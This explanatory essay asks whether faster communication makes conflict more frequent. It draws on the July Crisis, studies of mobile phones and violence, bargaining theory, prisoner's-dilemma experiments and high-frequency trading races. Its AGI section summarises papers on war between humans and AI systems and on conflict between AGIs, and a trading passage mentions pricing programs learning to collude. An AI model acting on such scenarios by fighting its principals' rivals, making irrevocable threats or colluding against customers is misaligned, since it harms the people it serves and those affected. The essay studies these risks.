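Yearly totals could still hide individual wars that fast communication helped to cause. Some historians think the First World War was one. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* dates the crisis from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June to Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August. For most of those five weeks, little happened in public. On 23 July, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline. Advance's *The Telegram That Opened the Century's Slaughterhouse* describes how it declared war five days later in an uncoded telegram to Serbia's prime minister. Within another week, most of the great powers were fighting.

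The historian Stephen Kern argues in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983) that the speed and number of telegrams overwhelmed diplomats. When a message took a week to arrive, a minister had that week to think, consult others and calm down. With the telegraph, he might have to answer the same day, before he knew what other governments had decided.

But the telegraph was just as fast during the slow first weeks of the crisis, and European governments had relied on it for half a century, including in several Balkan crises that did not lead to a general war. The telegraph made a 48-hour deadline practical, but Austria-Hungary chose to set one. Fast messages also gave rulers a last chance to stop. Kaiser Wilhelm II and Tsar Nicholas II exchanged telegrams in the final days, though historians disagree about whether they were sincerely trying to keep the peace.

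There are many other explanations for the war. According to 1914-1918-online, every great-power government feared that a major European war was inevitable, which may have made them less determined to prevent this one. *July Crisis*, a Reviews in History review of a book by T. G. Otte, contrasts historians who blame the Kaiser and his generals with those who blame a failure of diplomacy or of the international system. We can't tell from one crisis how much the telegraph added to any of these causes.

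Slow news has also done harm. On 16 June 1812, Britain announced that it would suspend trade restrictions that were among the United States' main grievances. Two days later, the United States declared war without knowing this. A telegraph might have prevented the war, but the fighting went on after the news arrived, and the two countries still disagreed over Britain's practice of forcing sailors from American ships into its navy.

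The same war also shows how slow news can prolong fighting. Negotiators in Ghent signed a peace treaty on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, before word of it had crossed the Atlantic, British troops attacked New Orleans and suffered about 2,000 casualties. The treaty still needed ratification, but commanders who knew about it would have had much less reason to fight. Faster news could have prevented those casualties without changing the number of wars.

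### Mobile phones

The spread of mobile phones is a better test than a single crisis because coverage reached some places years before others, so researchers can compare violence in places with and without a signal. The violence they study is mostly between governments and rebels, so their results may not apply to wars between states.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometres across. They compared which squares had mobile phone coverage in 2007 with which had deadly organised violence in 2008, controlling for factors including population, income, terrain, earlier violence and distance from the capital. An otherwise average square without coverage had about a 1 per cent chance of violence. Coverage added between 0.5 and 3 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

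Phones may help rebels organise. Rebels take great risks, but many people who do nothing will also benefit if the cause succeeds, so each person has a reason to leave the fighting to others. With phones, leaders can keep track of their members, spread news of government abuses and coordinate attacks by groups that are far apart.

Phone companies don't choose where to build towers at random, so Pierskalla and Hollenbach also tried to isolate the part of coverage that came from how well each country regulated its phone market. This raised the estimated effect to between 18 and 29 percentage points, which is hard to believe when only 3.3 per cent of all squares had any violence in 2008. Countries with better regulators probably differ in other ways that affect violence.

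In Iraq, by contrast, mobile phones seem to have reduced violence. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) combined the locations and start dates of 2,416 phone towers with military records of about 169,000 insurgent attacks between 2004 and 2009. They first compared monthly changes across 63 districts. Adding about two towers to a district predicted roughly 10 per cent fewer attacks the next month, though the effect faded after about two months.

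They then compared attacks around each tower for 120 days before and after it was switched on. Some towers brought a signal to new places, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. Attacks fell only around the towers that brought new coverage, by about 40 per cent. If companies had just built towers wherever they expected peace, attacks should have fallen around both kinds.

Shapiro and Weidmann think the main reason is that phones let civilians inform on insurgents more safely. Someone who saw a neighbour planting a bomb could call a tip line from home instead of meeting a soldier. Roadside bombings fell in newly covered areas even though insurgents could use phones to set off bombs. Phones also made insurgents easier to track. According to Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose*, intercepted calls played a key role in leading American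 forces to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq.

Part of the disagreement between the studies may come from their data. Shapiro and Weidmann object that the African study relies largely on news reports, and people with phones are more likely to tell outsiders about an attack. Reporters also tend to give the nearest city as the location, and cities usually get phone coverage first. Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated part of this criticism. They counted only events with at least one death, which are harder to miss, and found that the link between phone coverage and conflict was weaker far from capitals, where they would expect better reporting to matter most. Shapiro and Weidmann still think the true effect in Africa is probably much smaller than estimated.

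But both results could be right. Shapiro and Siegel's *Coordination and security* suggests that phones help rebels coordinate but also help people who support the government. The balance depends partly on whether the government can act on what it learns. Iraq's government had American military support, while many African governments had little capacity to follow up on tips.

Insurgents seem to have weighed the benefits and risks of phones differently from place to place. In Iraq, they spared phone towers and threatened companies that were slow to build them, while the Taliban in Afghanistan made companies switch towers off at night. Bailard (2015) retested the link between phones and violence in Africa by comparing ethnic groups instead of squares on a map, and found mixed evidence on why phones might lead to violence.

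Phones may also matter only when people already have a reason to act. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, studied protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. To isolate the effect of phones, they used the fact that lightning damages phone equipment, which slowed the spread of coverage in stormy areas. Before phones arrived, lightning had no link with protest, which suggests it affected protest only through coverage.

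The researchers found that phones increased protest during economic downturns but had no effect in good times. Their summary of the work, Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*, reports that when economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. Many protests are peaceful, so this isn't a measure of conflict, but it fits the idea that faster communication increases disputes only where people already have a reason for them.

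### Confounding and small numbers

The phone studies can compare thousands of places in the same year, but the world as a whole has no comparison group. As communication improved after 1870, the number of states quadrupled, trade and democracy spread, and several countries acquired nuclear weapons. Any of these changes could have hidden an effect of faster news on conflict.

Harrison and Wolf's series also begins four years after the transatlantic cable opened, so it excludes the largest single drop in the time news took to cross the ocean.

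Chance could also hide a moderate effect. If the 107 wars in the disputes dataset had happened at random, at a constant average rate, dividing the period in half would produce a split at least as uneven as 43 to 64 about one time in 20. A historian could therefore see wars become almost 50 per cent more frequent when the underlying rate had not changed, or miss a real rise of 20 or 30 per cent. Wars also tend to cluster, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

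The historical record is evidence against a very large effect. The transatlantic cable cut the delay in news between the continents more than a thousandfold. If wars had become more frequent in proportion, hundreds would have been under way at once, but Gleditsch and Pickering found that there were very rarely more than three wars between states in any year.

That may be because slow news was never the main limit on how often wars began. If two countries took ten years to drift into war and exchanged 20 important messages along the way, each taking 20 days to deliver and answer, instant communication would save 400 days. Such wars would become about 12 per cent more frequent, too small a change to detect among 107 wars. The countries would still spend the rest of the ten years thinking, arguing and arming, because the telegraph did little to speed up the thinking.

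## Do rivals cooperate more or less when they can react faster?

Researchers can isolate the effect of faster reactions with game theory and laboratory experiments, but not from the historical record, where too many other things changed at the same time. With either method, they have to explain why rational parties fight at all, since a deal would spare them the losses of fighting.

Suppose East and West both claim territory worth 100. A war would destroy a fifth of its value, and East would have a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it. On average, East would get 48 from a war (60 per cent of the remaining 80) and West would get 32. Any deal that gives East between 48 and 68 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that most explanations of war overlook such deals. An explanation must show why East and West can't agree on one of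 them, not just that East might gain from a war or that no world government would stop it.

Fearon finds two explanations for war convincing. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have a reason to lie about them. Or the two sides may see a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it. He finds a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, less convincing because countries can usually take turns or trade other concessions. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) treats indivisible prizes as another problem of trust. Two countries that both want a holy site could draw lots for it, which both would prefer to war, but the loser might fight anyway.

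### Hidden strength

Suppose West doesn't know how strong East is. A strong East would win a war 75 per cent of the time, so it won't accept less than 60 of the 100 at stake. A weak East would win half the time and would settle for 40. If West offers 60, it gets peace and keeps 40. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 when East is weak but faces a war worth only 20 to it when East is strong. If West thinks there is a one in five chance that East is strong, the low offer is worth 52 on average, so West makes it and accepts a one in five risk of war. East can't remove the risk by announcing that it is strong, because a weak East would make the same announcement.

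West may also start low and raise its offer until East accepts. If each offer and reply takes a month, ten rounds take ten months, while two programs could finish in a second. Faster offers therefore shorten such a dispute and avoid any losses from the delay. They also weaken West's position. A weak East might accept 40 today if it had to wait a year for 60, but not if 60 will come a second later. West may then have to offer nearly 60 from the start, so speed helps East, the side with private information.

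Some information comes only from fighting, and battles take time however fast messages travel. But uncertainty about the enemy's strength is a poor explanation for long wars, because each side learns a lot about the other in a few years of fighting. Powell cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Faster information might shorten the early part of such wars, but something other than this uncertainty must keep them going.

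Learning more can also make war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany, partly because they didn't know how much Hitler wanted. Powell argues that Britain went to war after it became more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. With better information, Britain might have fought sooner.

### Promises that power makes worthless

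A country that is growing stronger may want to promise not to exploit its strength later. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that a declining rival would like to accept this promise, but both countries know it will be worthless once the balance of power has changed. The rival may therefore attack while it still has the advantage.

Suppose that, in a dispute over the same territory, the rising country has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have a 70 per cent chance by the next round of talks. The declining country can expect 56 from a war now. If it waits, the rising country will be able to get 56 by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves the declining country at most 44, so it does better to attack now. If the rising country's chance will reach only 50 per cent, the declining country can still keep up to 60 at the next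 round, so waiting can leave it better off than attacking.

Powell gives a general condition for this. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is worth more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and both sides are very patient, the declining country attacks when the rising country's chance of winning will increase by more than

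*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

The limit is 25 percentage points if a war destroys a fifth of the prize. It rises to 100 points if the war destroys half, so no shift would be large enough.

Powell's condition is enough to cause war, but meeting more often, so that less power shifts between one meeting and the next, is not enough to prevent it. The declining country can look beyond the next meeting. Suppose the rise from 30 to 70 per cent takes two steps of 20 points, with talks after each. At the middle round, the rising country has no reason to settle for the 40 it could win by fighting then, because it can get 56 by waiting one more round. The declining country foresees this and attacks at the start.

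The rising country can try to compensate the declining country while the rising country is still weak, but paying enough takes time. Suppose the territory yields a steady income, both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and the rising country gives up all the income until the shift is complete. If the shift takes one year, this package is worth about 47 to the declining country, less than the 56 it expects from war. The shift would have to take almost five years for the package to be worth more than fighting. If power shifts within months, negotiating faster can't solve this problem unless the two sides also find a way to make promises binding.

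Small steps do help prevent war when the concessions themselves shift power. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory makes its new owner slightly stronger. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, the other keeps giving way, and they never fight. A mountain pass could break this pattern, because whoever holds it gains a large advantage at once. When war destroys a fixed share of the prize, war is certain only if the jump in power exceeds roughly the same 25 points.

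An advantage from striking first works in a similar way. A country that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival. In the same example, no deal is safe if a country's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does. Faster weapons make peace harder to keep if they increase this advantage, even if diplomats' messages also travel faster.

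Two papers apply these ideas to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's causes, but especially the inability to commit, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligent AI. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers a conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. It expects sudden gains in capability to make bargains hard to keep. It also expects hidden strength to be a problem, because people struggle to measure what AI systems can do or understand how they work.

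### Retaliation in repeated games

Rivals who can't make binding promises may still cooperate if they expect to meet again. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

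Now suppose the game continues indefinitely, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. The discount factor, δ, is how much a player values a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. Cooperating gives an average of 3 per round. Defecting gives 5 at first and 1 in every later round, with a weighted average of 5(1 − δ) + δ. Cooperation pays at least as well if

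3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5

If players discount the future at a rate *r*, the discount factor is δ = e^(−*r* × interval), where the interval is the time between rounds, so shorter intervals bring δ closer to 1. The table uses a rate of 1 per year, which would fit players who discount the future only because the relationship might end, and who see a 63 per cent chance of that happening within a year. The payoffs are rates per unit of time, so a shorter round also reduces the gain from one defection.

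| Time before the other player can retaliate | Discount factor | Average payoff from cooperating | Average payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.14 | 3 | 4.46 |
| 1 year | 0.37 | 3 | 3.53 |
| 6 months | 0.61 | 3 | 2.57 |
| 1 month | 0.92 | 3 | 1.32 |
| 1 day | 0.997 | 3 | 1.01 |

Cooperation becomes worthwhile once retaliation takes less than about eight months. With a one-day delay, a defector hardly gains anything before the punishment starts.

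Hanson worries that fast societies might be unstable, but in *Continuous Cooperation* (Overcoming Bias) he also points out that speed can help cooperation. It is hard to make people live longer or care more about the future, but it is often much easier to have them interact more frequently, which can help cooperation just as much. He asks which actions that can be changed quickly might help nations cooperate.

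Faster thinking helps cooperation that relies on the threat of retaliation only if the retaliation also comes faster. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a one-day wait as almost three years. If it discounted the future by subjective time at the same rate of 1 per year, its discount factor over that day would be about 0.06, and the threat of retaliation a day later would not deter it.

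The calculation also shows only that cooperation can last, not that it will. If both players always defect, neither has a reason to change, however short the rounds are. And if everyone knows which round is the last, the argument for cooperating seems to fail. No one can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

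### A dilemma in continuous time

People in lab experiments cooperate far more than this reasoning suggests. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, with a new random partner each time. In one version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and see the other player's choice almost instantly. In another, the minute had eight rounds, and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each round. In a third, only the final choice counted. The possible earnings were the same in all three versions.

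The researchers also varied the payoffs from defecting alone and from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation always paid 10, and a lone cooperator always got 0. The table gives the share of time the median pair spent in mutual cooperation, once players had some practice.

| Payoff from defecting alone | Payoff from mutual defection | Continuous | Eight rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
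| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In further sessions, the minute was split into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 rounds. The median pair did not cooperate when there were two or four rounds, but with 60 it cooperated almost as much as in continuous time. In between, cooperation rose nearly in a straight line as the delay became shorter.

Friedman and Oprea explain this by how little a player risks by cooperating. Suppose a player earns 18 points by defecting alone and 4 when both defect. A player who cooperates until the other defects, and then retaliates, earns at most 12τ points less than by defecting at the best possible time, where τ is the reaction time as a fraction of the game. In continuous time, τ was about 0.01, so the loss was at most 0.12 points, compared with the 10 points earned by cooperating for the full minute. With eight rounds, the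 loss could reach 1.5 points. A player who doesn't mind losing about a tenth of a point has little reason to defect early, so cooperation doesn't unravel backwards from the end of the game.

Fast reactions helped mostly by keeping defections short rather than by preventing them. In the continuous games, about half of the matches had at least one break from mutual cooperation, usually in the last three seconds. The median response to a defection took 0.6 seconds. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the pair went back to cooperating 85 per cent of the time.

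Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, tested whether cooperation between fast-reacting players depended on knowing when the game would end. They had 192 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna, play with partners they would never meet again. Players could change their choice every 0.16 seconds. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, while others ended at random, after about 20 or 60 seconds on average.

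| Ending | Average cooperation, 60-second games | Average cooperation, 20-second games |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Random | 66.9% | 52.3% |

The figures are lower than Friedman and Oprea's partly because they are averages, and a minority of habitual defectors pulls them down. The median player in the 60-second games with a fixed ending cooperated 84 per cent of the time. With practice, players in those games delayed their final defection from about six seconds before the end to about three. If they had been learning to reason backwards from the end, they should have defected earlier.

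But fast reactions didn't guarantee cooperation. Players could react just as fast in the short games with a random ending, yet the median player cooperated only 47 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated that even players who took a second to react could have sustained cooperation in games expected to last only two seconds.

All these players could see every move and undo their own, and none could disable the other. The results are good evidence about rivals such as two shops that watch each other's prices, but much weaker evidence about a country that fears losing its missiles in the first attack.

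### When fast reactions punish the innocent

Faster reactions can stop helping rivals cooperate when they can't see clearly what the others have done. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguish between lowering the interest rate, letting players act more often and giving them information sooner. All three changes help cooperation in the same way when players have perfect information. Their effects differ when information is imperfect, and acting more often can then make cooperation harder.

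Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, show how this can happen in a cartel. Two firms secretly agree to limit output to keep prices high. Neither can see how much the other produces, so each watches the market price. A low price might mean the other firm has cheated, or just that demand was weak. To deter cheating, they start a price war whenever the price falls too low, so honest firms sometimes punish each other by mistake.

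Over a month, much of the random variation in daily prices cancels out. Suppose cheating lowers a month's average price by two standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of a random change in that average). If the firms start a price war whenever the average is more than one standard deviation below normal, they will punish cheating in 84 per cent of the months when it happens, but they will also start a price war in 16 per cent of the months when everyone is honest.

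If the firms decide every day instead, they have less evidence for each decision and more chances to make a mistake. Cheating lowers one day's price by only about 0.37 of that day's standard deviation, because random changes have less chance to cancel out in a single day. If the firms keep the same rule, they will start a price war on 16 per cent of days when no one cheated, and almost every month will have one. They could keep the chance of a false alarm over 30 days at 16 per cent by reacting only to extremely low prices, but then they would catch only about 37 per cent of firms that cheated all month.

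Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that waiting a month before punishing anyone fails if the firms still check the price and can change their output each day. After two weeks of high prices, a firm can cheat with little risk that the monthly average will fall too far. After two weeks of low prices, each firm would like the other to cut output and prevent a price war. Both firms expect this, so both produce too much from the start.

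Reacting quickly still reduces what a cheat can gain before punishment. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that this benefit matters more when decisions are far apart and the problem of noise matters more when they are close together, so the best interval for collusion is in between. In their model, collusion becomes impossible when decisions are extremely frequent. Fines paid by one firm to the other don't help, because the price depends on total output and doesn't show which firm cheated.

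The result applies when information arrives as a continuous stream of small, noisy changes, but sudden events can have a different effect. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that in the earlier model by Pearce and colleagues, some cooperation survives frequent action if the news consists of occasional events that suggest cheating. Cooperation fails if the news consists only of occasional signs of good behaviour, because a short period without good news is too common to punish.

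Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate the problem with a real cartel of firms that made the amino acid lysine. The firms first tried to keep to a target price, but when prices fell they couldn't agree on who was responsible. They succeeded only after a trade association began collecting each firm's output figures every month. A firm that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less. The cartel solved its problem with better and less frequent information. Its customers would have been better off if it had failed, and customers would likewise be better off if pricing programs never learned to avoid competing with each other.

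A laboratory test gives this theory only limited support. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had 96 subjects at Tilburg University act as pairs of firms that saw only a noisy price. Depending on the group, they could change their output every one, two or three periods. The theory predicted that collusion could last only in the two-period group.

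Average cooperation rates were 24.7 per cent with one period, 25.4 per cent with two and 20.5 per cent with three, differences that were not statistically significant. As players gained experience, cooperation declined with the shortest and longest intervals but not with the middle one. By the last two of seven games, the middle interval had the highest rate, though its lead over the shortest was still not significant. The experiment did not find the large advantage for speed that Friedman and Oprea had found, but it doesn't show that speed destroys cooperation.

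Noise of this kind is common in disputes between states. A country can see tanks crossing its border, but it may not know whether a power cut was an accident or a cyberattack, or who was behind it. Quick retaliation could deter attacks with tanks, but after a power cut it could punish the wrong country.

### Would very capable AI systems still fight?

Much more capable agents might be able to solve the problems of hidden strength and broken promises. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with at least broadly human abilities, would do so. The essay is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*

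AGIs might be able to prove things about themselves that people can't. An AGI could let its rival inspect a copy of it, which would show how strong it was and what it had committed to do. If this were possible, the strongest agents would want to reveal their strength to get better deals. The next strongest would then do the same to distinguish themselves from weaker ones, and so on, until rivals assumed that any agent that revealed nothing was weak.

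An agent might still withhold information if disclosing it would reveal a vulnerability. Clifton suggests that two agents could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what a deal requires. They could also settle their dispute by a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a war would. To make an agreement last, they could build a successor whose goal is to carry it out, like Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots.

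Clifton gives several reasons why this might not work. Building agents that others can inspect may take time, and an agent that stopped to do so could fall behind its rivals. Early AGIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect each other or redesign themselves. Even very advanced agents could be too complex to understand without simulations that take a lot of computation. Clifton expects the first two problems mainly early in a transition to AGI in which several rival systems develop side by side.

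Incompatible commitments could also cause conflict, even if agents could prove everything about themselves and make unbreakable promises. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and each irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets at least 60. Each may have expected the other to accept 40, and would have benefited from committing if it had been right, but the two commitments together make a deal impossible. Speed could make this worse. An agent that commits first may be able to force its rival to adapt, so each has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done.

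Clifton suggests that agents could agree to use a second bargaining procedure if their first commitments clash, and a third if the second fails. An agent could also adopt a surrogate goal, which means caring about something harmless as if it mattered. For example, if it would concede as much to stop a rival from simulating clouds as to stop a real attack, the rival could threaten to simulate clouds instead, and carrying out the threat would do no damage.

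Some agents might fight because they don't mind conflict much. An agent that enjoyed harming its rival, or would rather punish it forever than compromise, would accept fewer deals. Clifton considers the extreme cases unlikely but thinks training could produce milder versions. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by lowering its opponent's score instead of raising its own.

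One objection to this argument comes from Powell, who considers failures of coordination a weak explanation for war unless a theory also shows why parties would settle into an outcome that is worse for everyone. Clifton answers that rational agents may not know each other's strategies, so both can guess reasonably and still make incompatible commitments. This shows that such a conflict is possible, but not that it is likely. Another objection is that very capable agents should be able to foresee the danger and avoid committing too early, though an agent that waits may lose out to one that doesn't.

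People, states and animals with different aims have often traded, avoided each other or coexisted, which gives some reason for optimism. But most of them can't make unbreakable commitments within seconds, so their record may be a poor guide to agents that can. Clifton's list of causes also assumes that agents always choose what they expect to serve their goals best. Real AI systems make mistakes, which adds causes of conflict the list leaves out.

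It is also unclear whether better but still imperfect tools for making commitments would reduce conflict. Clifton warns that if agents became somewhat better at making credible commitments, they might make more threats, and they would have to carry out some of them.

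## What happened to competition when trading reached machine speed?

Financial markets, unlike experiments with students, can show what rivals do when speed is worth billions. In the 1990s, people still handled most trades. Computers have since taken over, and the fastest firms now react in millionths of a second. Exchanges record every message these firms send, so researchers can count the contests between firms and estimate what those contests cost.

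### How a race works

Many high-frequency trading firms are market makers. A market maker posts two quotes, a price at which it will buy a share and a slightly higher price at which it will sell. The gap between them is the spread, which investors pay to be able to trade immediately. The market maker's main risk is that news will change the share's value before the firm can change its quotes.

Suppose a market maker in New York offers to sell 100 shares of a fund that tracks the American stock market for $100.01 each. Good news then pushes up the price of stock-market futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) in Chicago, and the fund is now worth $100.05. For a few thousandths of a second, the New York offer stays at $100.01. The market maker rushes to cancel it while other firms rush to accept it. The exchange handles messages in the order they arrive. If the cancellation arrives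 first, nobody gains anything. If another firm's order arrives first, that firm makes $4 at the market maker's expense, and the exchange tells everyone else that they were too late.

Traders call this latency arbitrage, or "sniping". It requires no secret information or speed advantage, because all the firms can see the price in Chicago and the owner of an old quote can lose even to firms that are no faster. If five equally fast firms react to the news, one is trying to cancel its old quote while the other four are trying to trade on it, so the owner loses four times out of five. That costs it $3.20 on average each time the price jumps. If it trades 2,000 shares with ordinary investors between jumps, it has to charge them an extra 0.16 cents a share to break even.

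The result of this calculation doesn't depend on how fast the five firms are. If they all became ten times faster, the owner would still lose four times out of five, and investors would still pay the extra 0.16 cents. But if only one firm became faster, it would win every race, whether it was sniping or cancelling its own quotes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Every firm spends money that all of them would rather save, as did the two firms that each bought a faster system to compete for $100, but here investors bear the cost through the spread. Any market that serves whoever arrives first can create the same incentive, including one where AI agents shop on people's behalf.

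### A race every minute

Ordinary market data leave out attempts to trade or cancel that came too late, so a race looks like a single trade. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used London Stock Exchange data that included these failed attempts, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had obtained using its legal powers. The data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same quote at almost the same time and some succeeded while others failed.

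The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it behind the winner's. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume. When races could include messages up to three thousandths of a second apart, the figure rose to 44 per cent.

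Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of wins and 87 per cent of losses. They did about 80 per cent of the sniping but posted only 42 per cent of the quotes that snipers hit, so money flowed to them from the rest of the market.

The average prize in a race was about half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move), or around £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money a second later. But these small sums add up. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping works like a tax of about 0.005 per cent on other trades, or roughly 50 pence on a trade of £10,000, and that eliminating it would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They conclude that households saving for retirement needn't worry about this, but that it matters to large investors.

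"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that races to trade first are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. The estimate extrapolates from one exchange to all stock markets and excludes futures, bonds and currencies. It measures the money at stake rather than the waste, since firms keep some of that money as profit and spend the rest on equipment and engineers.

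Newer data are harder to interpret. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), treats races as the leading explanation for trades that occur a few microseconds apart. But the exchange's public data don't include failed attempts to trade, so the study can't rule out other causes, such as how the exchange groups orders.

### Faster traders, same prize

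Traders race each other hundreds of times a day over the shares of every large company. That count alone doesn't show that faster trading leads to more frequent conflict. To test that, researchers need to know whether races became more common as traders got faster.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) compared the price of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with the price of a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices should move together, and a firm can profit when one briefly lags behind the other. According to Romero's summary of their findings in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015), the typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only seven thousandths by 2011, while the profit from each one stayed about the same.

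Faster trading also didn't change how often the opportunities arose. It only raised the speed a firm needed to win them. Opportunities came more often when prices moved a lot and less often when markets were calm. If their number had grown in proportion to speed, there would have been about 14 times as many in 2011 as in 2005.

In the London data, profits from races also seem to depend on how busy the market is. Daily differences in trading volume accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in those profits, though partly because the races themselves add to volume.

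This evidence has a weakness because speed could also change how prices move. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) follows Budish and his co-authors in counting an opportunity whenever the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices jumps past an earlier quote by at least a set amount. If faster traders broke one large jump into several small steps, the count could fall even if firms raced just as often.

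The profit available can also shrink as traders get faster. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studied cryptocurrency traders who make two trades in quick succession to profit from price differences. On Binance, a large exchange, the two trades were once usually 70 to 80 thousandths of a second apart. The gap later shrank to less than ten, and the profit from each pair of trades fell. Competition seems to have caused both changes.

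### What investors gained

Defenders of fast trading point out that machines made buying and selling shares much cheaper. A computer can update quotes for thousands of companies at once and costs far less than a room full of dealers. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) tested this claim using a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange, which began publishing new quotes automatically, first for some shares and later for others. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies, and made quotes a better guide to what shares were worth.

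Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic markets have been good for investors overall, but they note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Investors may have gained a lot when computers replaced human dealers, but very little when computers that react in 10 microseconds replaced ones that react in 20.

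Some later improvements in speed did help. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, cite research from Sweden, where spreads fell by 2 per cent after the exchange offered market makers a better connection. In Japan, spreads fell by 10 per cent after the exchange upgraded its system. A market maker that can cancel its quotes sooner loses less to snipers and can charge investors less.

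The effects may also reach beyond the market. International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) reports that recent studies found effects on companies' financing costs and investment decisions that vary by company. Average trading costs also leave out rare breakdowns such as the Flash Crash of 2010.

### Rain between Chicago and New York

Weather has repeatedly interrupted the fastest firms' lead, which helps researchers separate the effect of being fast from the effect of being faster than others.

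In 2010, Spread Networks laid a $300 million fibre-optic cable from Chicago to New York. It went through the Appalachian Mountains, a more direct route than that of an older cable, which followed railway lines. But by the end of that year, the first microwave network between the two markets was running. Microwaves travel faster through air than light does through glass, and the towers stand in an almost straight line, so these networks were soon about 30 per cent faster than cable. Only a small group of firms had access to them, and heavy rain or snow anywhere along the route could interrupt the signal.

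Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, compared trading in wet and dry weather in 2011 and 2012. When it rained or snowed, prices in New York reacted to prices in Chicago two thousandths of a second later, which is the extra time a signal takes by cable instead of microwave. In wet weather, the cost of trading fell by up to 5.2 per cent, and market makers' losses to traders who acted on news before them fell by up to 6.7 per cent.

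Bad weather might also affect traders' moods, so Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), an earlier version of the paper, repeated the analysis using only rain and snow in Ohio. All the networks crossed the state, but few financial firms had offices there. The results held. Prices also became less volatile when the networks failed, and traders made fewer trades, as one would expect if snipers had lost some opportunities.

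In the winter of 2012–13, one network's owner began selling the latest prices to anyone who paid a modest fee, and others soon did the same. After that, rain no longer affected trading costs. Costs fell and stayed lower, and trading increased in most of the funds the researchers studied.

Far more traders now had the fast signal, so the whole market had become faster and cheaper to trade in. The harm in 2011 and 2012 therefore came from the gap between the fastest firms and everyone else.

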